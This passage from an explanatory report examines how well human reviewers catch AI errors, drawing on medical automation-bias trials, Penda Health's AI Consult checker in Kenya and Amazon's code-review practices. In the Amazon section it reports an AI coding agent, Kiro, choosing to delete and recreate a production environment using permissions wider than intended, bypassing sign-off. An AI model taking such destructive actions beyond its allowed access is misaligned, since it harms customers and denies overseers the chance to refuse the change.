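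The evidence on how well experience protects people from AI errors is less clear. Very experienced readers in Dratsch's experiment lost almost half their accuracy, while the most experienced readers of brain scans lost none. One possible reason for the difference is that Dratsch's readers had just seen the system get ten cases right in a row. The order of work may also matter, since Xu found that physicians, too, deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

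Experience may also protect better against false alarms than against missed findings. An expert can inspect a spot that the AI wrongly marks and dismiss it, but when the AI misses a tumour, she has no mark to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The readers were working professionals, but the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

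### Why years of experience did not predict who gained

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They analysed the work of 140 radiologists on 324 patient cases, with predictions from a real AI model. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of 15 findings, such as a lesion, was present on a chest X-ray. A radiologist's error was the distance between her estimate and a reference probability. The benefit of AI was her error without it minus her error with it.

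The benefit ranged from a loss of about 1.3 points to a gain of about 1.4. Yu and colleagues tried to predict which half of the radiologists would benefit more, using years of experience, specialism in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. A perfect prediction would have separated a half that gained 0.47 points on average from a half that lost 0.36. Their prediction was useless, since the radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points and those predicted to benefit less gained 0.09.

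Radiologists' skill without the AI didn't reliably predict how much they benefited from it either. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, they found a clear link between weaker performance and greater benefit. When they used separate cases, the link was no longer statistically significant. Using the same cases can mislead because a radiologist who has bad luck on some unaided cases will probably do better on them another time, with or without help, so the AI will seem to have helped her.

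Other researchers did find that less experienced readers gain more from AI. The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* includes an experiment in which 18 readers looked for lung nodules. With AI, those with under five years of experience became about as good at finding nodules as those with ten or more. But many of the experiments in the review had only one reader at a given level of experience, so one unusually good or bad radiologist could produce the whole effect.

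Yu's and Dratsch's results can both be right, because Yu and colleagues averaged the benefit over good and bad predictions, while Dratsch and colleagues looked at the bad ones separately. Suppose an AI system is right in nine cases out of ten. A beginner's estimates improve by 2 points when it is right and worsen by 12 when it is wrong, an average gain of 0.6 points. An expert's improve by 1 point and worsen by 3, which also averages 0.6. An experiment that measured only the average benefit would find no difference between them, although the beginner's estimates worsen four times as much when the AI is wrong.

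The two experiments also separated novices from experts at different levels of experience. Yu and colleagues split their radiologists at six years, so the more experienced half could include both someone in her seventh year and someone close to retirement. If resistance to wrong advice develops only after 15 years or so, that split would partly hide it. Their result is also consistent with a moderate effect of experience, because the two averages, 0.09 and 0.07, are each uncertain by about 0.3 points either way. That is large compared with the 0.83 points that separated the better half from the worse.

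Both teams found that wrong AI predictions make radiologists perform worse. Years of experience seem a poor guide to who will benefit from an AI tool on average. But Dratsch's experiment is more relevant to choosing someone to sign off on the tool's output and catch its mistakes, and it supports choosing someone with long experience.

### Instruction in using AI

As a safeguard, a course on AI would take far less time than 15 years of practice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the original recommendations,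 while the other half got a version in which the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors with the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

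These averages understate how much the errors hurt accuracy, because half the cases in the second group contained no planted error. If those doctors matched the other group's 90.5% on the error-free cases, they got only about 62% of the cases with errors right. Some of them didn't look at the advice, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune to AI errors, but they might have done worse without it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez points out. Sound AI advice was also valuable. In another trial by Qazi's team, with 58 doctors, those using GPT-4o scored 71%, against 43% for those using conventional resources, according to LUMS, his university in Pakistan.

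A course on language models may also address only part of the problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. If people defer to advice in general, knowing how a language model works won't do much to prevent this.

A short introduction to prompting did not protect management consultants from AI errors either. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as generating product ideas and planning how to bring them to market, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work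 rated about 40% higher in quality. Those who had scored below average on an earlier task improved more than those who had scored above average. Some of that difference could be regression to the mean, which Yu and colleagues describe, since people who did unusually badly on the first task would tend to improve anyway.

The researchers also designed one business case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants could solve it only by combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Of those without AI, 84.5% got it right, against 60.0% and 70.6% in the two AI groups. Even the better AI group was about 14 points behind, so the prompting overview did not protect the consultants who received it. That makes sense, because prompting a model well is a different skill from checking its answers.

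The paper appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), but the experiment used a 2023 model. A current model might well solve that business case. The experiment is still useful evidence of how professionals behave when a model that has been helping them gives a wrong answer.

### Practice on the AI's failures

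Another approach is to let people see the system fail while they are learning to use it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with a simulated process-control task and an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

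By contrast, the radiologists in Dratsch's study first saw ten correct suggestions in a row. New users of a good AI system have a similar, unplanned introduction, because the system is right nearly every time in their first weeks.

At the bank, the manager could collect 20 old loan files with known outcomes, including five that the AI system rated wrongly, and ask the analyst to find those five. The analyst might learn that the system tends to mistake a temporary closure for refurbishment for a sign of failing sales. She wouldn't learn how to assess loans in general, and she could still miss kinds of error that weren't in the 20 files. The exercise would also go out of date whenever the vendor replaced the model.

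Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and that training alone doesn't prevent it (cited in Tan, 2026, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*). Medical educators are nevertheless trying training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI and then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. The students had not yet begun their clinical placements, so they were learning about AI before they had much clinical experience.

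Practice on failures could also make people too suspicious. The weak reviewer in the earlier example left 4.95% of decisions wrong when the AI system erred in 5% of cases. If training raises her detection rate from 20% to 50% but also raises her false override rate from 1% to 3%, 5.35% of her decisions will be wrong, which is worse than before the training or with no review at all.

Doctors seem to disregard a lot of good advice from AI. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Evaluations of AI courses should therefore measure how often graduates reject good advice as well as how often they catch bad advice.

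### Whether rarer errors are harder to catch

Newer models generally make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Reviewers might catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain, either because they check less carefully or because those mistakes are harder to see.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases, so the newer model's own accuracy had little effect on the results. Adding accuracy ratings to the recommendations raised the doctors' scores by 7.6 percentage points, which suggests that doctors without the ratings were still missing errors they could have caught. But every doctor got some flawed advice, so the trial can't show whether that advice did less harm than in the GPT-4o trial.

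There is better evidence on which errors people miss. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with CORA, an AI assistant the researchers built to answer dermatology questions and cite guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the cited sources supported them, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

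In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

If a better version of CORA made none of the 25 errors that lacked apparent support, doctors who had been right would see 23 wrong answers instead of 48. But the number of correct answers they gave up would fall only from 17 to 15, because they were already resisting nearly all of the errors that were removed. Their resistance to wrong advice would drop from 65% to 35%, even though none of them had become less careful.

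Nobody knows whether AI systems will improve in this order, though it seems plausible that developers find the obvious errors first. The samples are also small. The doctors rated the sources after reading CORA's answer, so some may have seen support in a source because the answer had already persuaded them. In this experiment, CORA used Llama-4 Scout, which is not among the strongest models of 2026.

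None of these experiments varied how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show whether people relax as errors become rarer. Testing this would take many more cases. Dratsch and colleagues needed 40 mammograms to show each reader 12 wrong suggestions, and would have needed 1,200 with a system that errs in 1% of cases. Researchers use high error rates to save time, which gives their participants more chances to become suspicious than an ordinary reviewer would have. On the other hand, a reviewer may take more care when a real patient is waiting for the result.

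### Skill loss among experienced doctors

Experience helps a reviewer catch AI errors only as long as she keeps the skill that came with it. In a 2025 study reviewed by Sánchez, Budzyń and colleagues examined whether doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres lost skill after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI helps by marking possible adenomas on the screen. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, this assistance raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

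Budzyń and colleagues counted only colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods. For example, if doctors used the AI for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have fewer to find, and the rate would drop with no loss of skill. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could only adjust for what they had measured. Three months is too short to tell whether any loss would last.

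Even if the loss is real, a centre that always uses AI might still find more adenomas than before. The danger is that doctors would have to find the cases the AI misses using the unaided skill that has declined. Unlike these doctors, people who learn the work with AI from the start may never fully acquire that skill, which is also a worry about junior programmers. Sánchez suggests that hospitals regularly test how well clinicians perform without AI, but says this proposal still needs its own trial.

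## Clinical officers with an AI checker in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, which receive more than 1,000 visits a day. Patients usually see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers in Kenya study for three years, then spend a year as supervised interns. After that, they can diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask.

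Penda offers some of the best evidence that AI can help people with less training than a doctor make consequential decisions. Its clinical officers make their own decisions first, and its tool, AI Consult, then checks those decisions rather than proposing ones for the officers to approve.

### How AI Consult checks a visit

The officer types notes into an electronic record as she sees the patient. Each time she leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends her notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that the response takes under three seconds on average. The prompt describes Penda's clinics and Kenyan guidelines, and gives examples of what deserves each of three colours:

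- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern. The officer must look at the alert and acknowledge it before she can continue, but she can still leave her decision unchanged.

In one case, an officer diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test also showed anaemia. A red alert flagged that the diagnosis omitted the anaemia, and the officer added it. In another, an officer withdrew an unnecessary antibiotic for a toddler with diarrhoea.

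Yellow alerts can also change a patient's care. In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She received an alert about his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri believes she would have sent him home without the alert.

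Penda reached this design by trial and error. In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to press a button to ask for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice. For the second version, Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

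### Why it matters who decides first

A clinical officer at Penda who ignores AI Consult gives the same care she would have given without it. The patient misses any help the tool could have offered but isn't exposed to its mistakes, unlike the bank's customer when the manager approves an AI draft without paying attention. The officer also forms her own view before she sees the advice. Researchers have tested this arrangement in the laboratory as a defence against automation bias.

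The earlier error formula also applies when an AI checks the officer's decisions. Here e is the share of her decisions that are wrong, d is the share of those wrong decisions that she corrects because of an alert, and f is the share of her right decisions that she changes to wrong ones because of an alert. For the alerts to reduce her errors, d/f must again exceed (1 − e)/e, which is 19 for someone who errs in 5% of cases but only about 1.9 for someone who errs in 35%. A checker that raises many false alarms can therefore help people who make many mistakes but do harm if a specialist who rarely errs follows the same alerts.

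### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study included 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it. For those without it, the system ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579.

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which officers had the tool or what the study was about. They scored the history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

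The table gives the results from 1 March, after the officers had had a month to get used to the tool. The last two columns are calculated from the other two. For example, avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits is a fall of 5.5 percentage points. If that is a 16% reduction, the starting rate was about 35%.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Implied rate without AI | Implied rate with AI |
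|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

Even with AI, the raters found a treatment error in about half the visits. Treatment here includes advice to the patient and follow-up plans, so not every error was a wrong medicine.

Raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the system's last response on the diagnosis was green, and in 46.2% where it was red. Red therefore indicated a higher risk of error, but an officer who stopped thinking whenever she saw green would miss many mistakes. The tool can also only check what the officer has typed. In three of the 12 safety incidents that staff reported during the rollout, it could not have helped because the patient had left early or the notes lacked the necessary detail.

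The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. At that pace, a clinical officer working eight hours without breaks would see 29 patients instead of 37.

### What coaching and monitoring added

Penda trained the officers at the launch but did little else in the first month to encourage them to use the tool. At the start of that month, 35–40% of visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same among officers who couldn't see the alerts, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda's staff read the alerts, found them generally sound and decided to promote the tool more actively.

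From March, at each clinic, the branch manager and a respected colleague called a peer champion explained the tool's strengths and limits to officers and coached them individually. Training sessions covered real cases in which somebody had acted on a red alert. Some officers usually wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so coaches taught them to write during the visit, when they could still change the plan. Penda also sent each officer their rate of unresolved red alerts and showed them which tenth of their colleagues they ranked in.

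| Measure | First month | After active rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with an unresolved red alert, officers with AI | 35–40% | fell to 20% |
| The same, officers without AI | 35–40% | about 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These figures suggest that coaching mattered, but we can't tell how much from them, because Penda also fixed slow responses and unreliable alerts during the first month. The estimates are also uncertain enough that the reduction in diagnostic errors could plausibly have been as high as 17.1% in the first month and as low as 6.9% afterwards. For errors in ordering tests, the reduction was slightly smaller after the coaching began.

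Ranking staff by unresolved alerts somewhat resembles the target reported at naviHealth, where coordinators had to stay close to the software's predictions. An officer who wants a better rank has a reason to follow AI Consult even when it is wrong. One officer complained that the tool marked her injections red although she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. The pressure at Penda seems to have been much milder, since managers praised and coached people and had checked the quality of the alerts first. But a high rate of unresolved alerts can mean that an officer didn't see the alerts, didn't read them or had good reasons to disagree, and the only way to tell which is to read the cases.

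Officers with the tool also made fewer mistakes before it intervened. The share of their visits in which any part of the notes was rated red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool was teaching the officers, which would be the opposite of the skill loss that researchers suspected among Polish endoscopists. The officers may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Penda could distinguish between these explanations by switching the tool off for a few weeks and checking whether the officers' decisions remained better.

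### Whether better notes meant better care

All but one of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI also paid for the study and helped analyze the data. Random assignment and raters who didn't know which group each note came from make it harder for these interests to distort the results, but don't fix the problem that the raters saw only notes.

Officers with AI wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end. A rater can't tell whether an officer failed to ask a question or failed to record the answer, so fuller notes may explain some of the improvement. History errors fell the most, which fits this explanation. But raters also found fewer wrong medicines in the AI group, which is harder to explain by fuller notes.

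When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. This makes the error rates doubtful, but it weakens the comparison between the groups less, because random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one.

The patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients are also poor judges of some decisions. Those whose medicines the raters thought inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

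Two patients in the safety reports died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose officer did not have the tool. The system logged several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but did not show them to the officer. The other was an infant with low blood oxygen whose officer had the tool. It produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but the visit was early in the first month, when alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In three cases the tool failed to prevent harm, including one in which an officer prescribed a medicine unsafe in early pregnancy.

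### The randomised trial

A later trial at all 16 clinics measured patient outcomes. *Nature Medicine* published it in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

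Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). WEMU nevertheless reports 23% lower odds of failure with AI, after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics: one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. The plausible range for the adjusted result ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that AI Consult improves patients' health.

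The trial also could not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some officers in the comparison group may have used AI Consult in the earlier rollout, which ended four days before the trial began. If they kept what they had learned, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

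Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI, for both diagnosis and treatment plan. This supports the earlier result, which came from a different panel. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no part in designing or analysing it. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two authors held stock options in Penda.

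The results for particular conditions were less encouraging. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with AI and 79% without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed for it with AI and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trial found no clear improvement for malaria medicines or childhood malnutrition either. Some of these groups were small, but if AI Consult made care much better across the board, one would expect some sign of it here. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

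The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4%.

So the officers kept real authority over their decisions but often used it badly. Their more common mistake was failing to make full use of good advice, whereas people in the mammogram experiments accepted wrong advice. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial offered no incentives to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have weakened the tool's effect on patients, but no randomised trial has compared the tool with and without coaching.

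### What other organisations could copy

The bank could work in the same order. The analyst would write her own assessment of the bakery, and an AI system would check it against the accounts before anyone told the customer. If she had written that sales were collapsing, an alert might prompt her to check whether the bakery had closed for part of the year.

Whoever receives an alert still needs to know what to do with it. Njeri's tool prompted her to check the baby's heart, but her training let her recognise what she heard. Clinical officers have four years of preparation and can examine the patient again. Penda's results therefore fit Autor's argument that AI can extend what people with foundational training do, but they provide little evidence about people without that training.

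Other organisations can easily copy the silent running by logging the alerts a checker would have raised and having experts read a sample before anyone relies on it. If they then show the alerts to only half the staff, they can find out whether the alerts change anything. Without that comparison, Penda might not have noticed that its officers were ignoring the red alerts.

Other features depended on the clinics. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and it had written guidelines to check decisions against and a quality team that could monitor more than 8,000 model responses a day. An older, rule-based reminder system and other quality work had already raised its compliance with guidelines from about 40% to over 90%. A company that bought access to the same model would not get any of this with it. If its staff made fewer mistakes than raters found at Penda, it would also need a checker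 with fewer false alarms.

The design also removes much of the financial appeal of delegating to AI, because the officer does all the work herself and then spends more time on the alerts. The extra time may be small, since the median visit in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups, but the tool didn't make visits shorter. Penda saves money only compared with employing doctors, who are scarce in Kenya. A bank that wants its analyst to get through more files would have little reason to make her write each assessment before the AI sees it.

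## Senior review of AI-assisted code at Amazon

Software companies mostly adopt AI to get more work done, so they tend to reverse Penda's order. The AI tool drafts the code, an engineer submits it and a colleague approves it. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon required a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted code from junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon denies making this rule. Such a rule is an obvious idea for a company worried about inexperienced staff, but whether it works depends on how much a senior engineer can check.

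### Two accounts of the March outages

In early March, shoppers on Amazon's retail website could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) counts this among four high-severity incidents in a single week. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March to discuss the outages.

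A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, quotes the newspaper's further claim that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon engineers already reviewed each other's code, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out, so the rule would have added a dedicated approval by someone senior.

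Amazon published its reply on 11 March, according to Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI were false, and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial assertions.

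It is unclear how many of the incidents over those months involved AI. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing note, and the later one no longer mentioned AI. Somebody may have removed the reference because it was wrong or embarrassing. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has provided no data that outsiders could use to check this, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

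It is also unclear what happened to the sign-off rule. Treadwell wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, so it planned some extra checking. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. If that rule covered every change, with or without AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users. But this is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why the Financial Times mentioned junior and mid-level engineers.

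### Who could have stopped the outages

In Amazon's brief account of the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have.

The engineer evidently had permission to act and could have checked the advice against a current source. Whoever maintained the wiki could have prevented the error earlier. Amazon does not say whether a colleague reviewed the action. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date, and might never have learned that the engineer had relied on it. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes might not have helped either, since someone who follows AI advice by hand leaves no AI-written code to flag.

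The other disputed outage happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. It interrupted Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, for 13 hours. The Financial Times' sources said, according to GeekWire, that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

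Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (access rights that somebody had set wrongly). It argues that the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It adds that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the second outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

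The two sides disagree more about what caused the December outage than about what happened. An AI agent can choose a destructive action while using access that it should never have had. Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, but it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. The deletion therefore seems never to have reached anyone who could have refused it. Whoever configured the role could have prevented the outage, but a more attentive reviewer would not have helped.

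Orosz holds the engineer responsible for letting the agent run without guardrails, but concedes that agents can do damage in ways developers don't expect. If the engineer had inherited the role from someone else, blaming them alone would come close to making them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

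### What a reviewer can see in a change

Engineers usually propose a change through a *pull request*, which shows colleagues the lines of code to add and remove. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared code. A reviewer can often spot a missing check or a clumsy calculation from those lines alone, but can tell little from them about how the change will affect the rest of the system.

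Suppose a junior engineer at an online shop asks an AI tool to stop price lookups from failing. The tool suggests waiting ten seconds for an answer instead of two. The pull request shows one changed number, and the tests pass. But the checkout page holds a connection open during each lookup, and it has only a few hundred connections. When the price database slows down on a busy evening, the longer waits use up every connection and nobody can pay.

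A senior engineer who remembers how the checkout works will reject this change, but an equally skilled engineer from another team will probably approve it unless she checks every program that uses the price lookup.

That examination is most of the work. To judge the change properly, the reviewer has to understand the original problem, find out what depends on the code and consider other solutions. An author who wrote the code unaided has usually done some of this and can explain it. If the junior accepted the AI's suggestion without understanding it, the senior has to do all of it herself. If she could make the change herself with AI in two hours, and a careful review takes an hour and a half, the junior has saved her only half an hour.

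### One senior and five juniors

Suppose this senior engineer supervises five juniors, who each submit four changes a week. She has 20 hours a week for reviews, and a careful one takes an hour. One change in 20 contains a serious fault, and a careful review catches 60% of these faults. When she runs out of time, she approves the remaining changes unread, without knowing which are risky.

| Situation | Changes per week | Hours needed for careful review | Share she can review carefully | Serious faults that she misses per week |
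|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Output doubles | 40 | 40 | 50% | 1.4 |
| Output doubles and each review takes 50% longer | 40 | 60 | 33% | 1.6 |

The juniors' output doubles, but missed faults rise to three and a half or four times their previous number. In the second row, AI would have to cut the share of faulty changes from 5% to about 1.4% to keep missed faults at 0.4 a week.

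If she reviewed full-time, she could cover every change in the second row but only two-thirds of those in the third. She would then do no engineering of her own, and might gradually lose touch with the system she is supposed to know. Requiring two reviews per change, as in the reported reset, would double the hours again.

### A company that doubled its output

Something similar happened at a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same months and estimate that AI accounts for a smaller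 increase, to about 1.5 times the earlier output. The developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact effect is uncertain.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company made up much of the difference with AI reviews.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
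| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without commenting, but probably not all the extra approvals were careful.

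Engineers' gains from AI did not differ significantly by seniority. Senior engineers were therefore submitting more code for review while also having more to review, and juniors were not the main source of the extra work.

A company also can't assume that reviewers will look hardest at the least experienced people's work. *On Autopilot?* (2026), an analysis of open-source projects, reports that AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. For changes made without AI, the pattern was reversed. The contributors with little ownership may have been doing easier tasks, which would justify some of the difference.

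AI use doesn't always mean less review, either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects from 224 organisations, the human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

### What flat revert rates show

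At the company He and colleagues studied, the thinner reviews had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. We would expect more reverts if reviewers had started approving much more broken code, so this is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

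The flat revert rate is much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. Failures can increase while the rate stays flat. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 changes include 10 reverts, and 3,100 include 31. The rate also excludes faults that developers repair with a new change, and it gives reverting a change that misspelt a button the same weight as reverting one that closed the shop for six hours.

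He and colleagues therefore also looked for later bug fixes. An author who merged an AI-labelled change was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code over the next week. The author was also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests a general rise in activity more than extra faults. The test couldn't link a fix to the change that made it necessary, and it would miss faults that took months to appear.

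We also can't tell from the flat rates whether the lost human reviews mattered. The automated reviewers may have caught as many faults as people used to, or the human reviews may have been catching few. As with the insurers' denials, a careful second review of a random sample would help settle this.

### Limits that work without a reviewer

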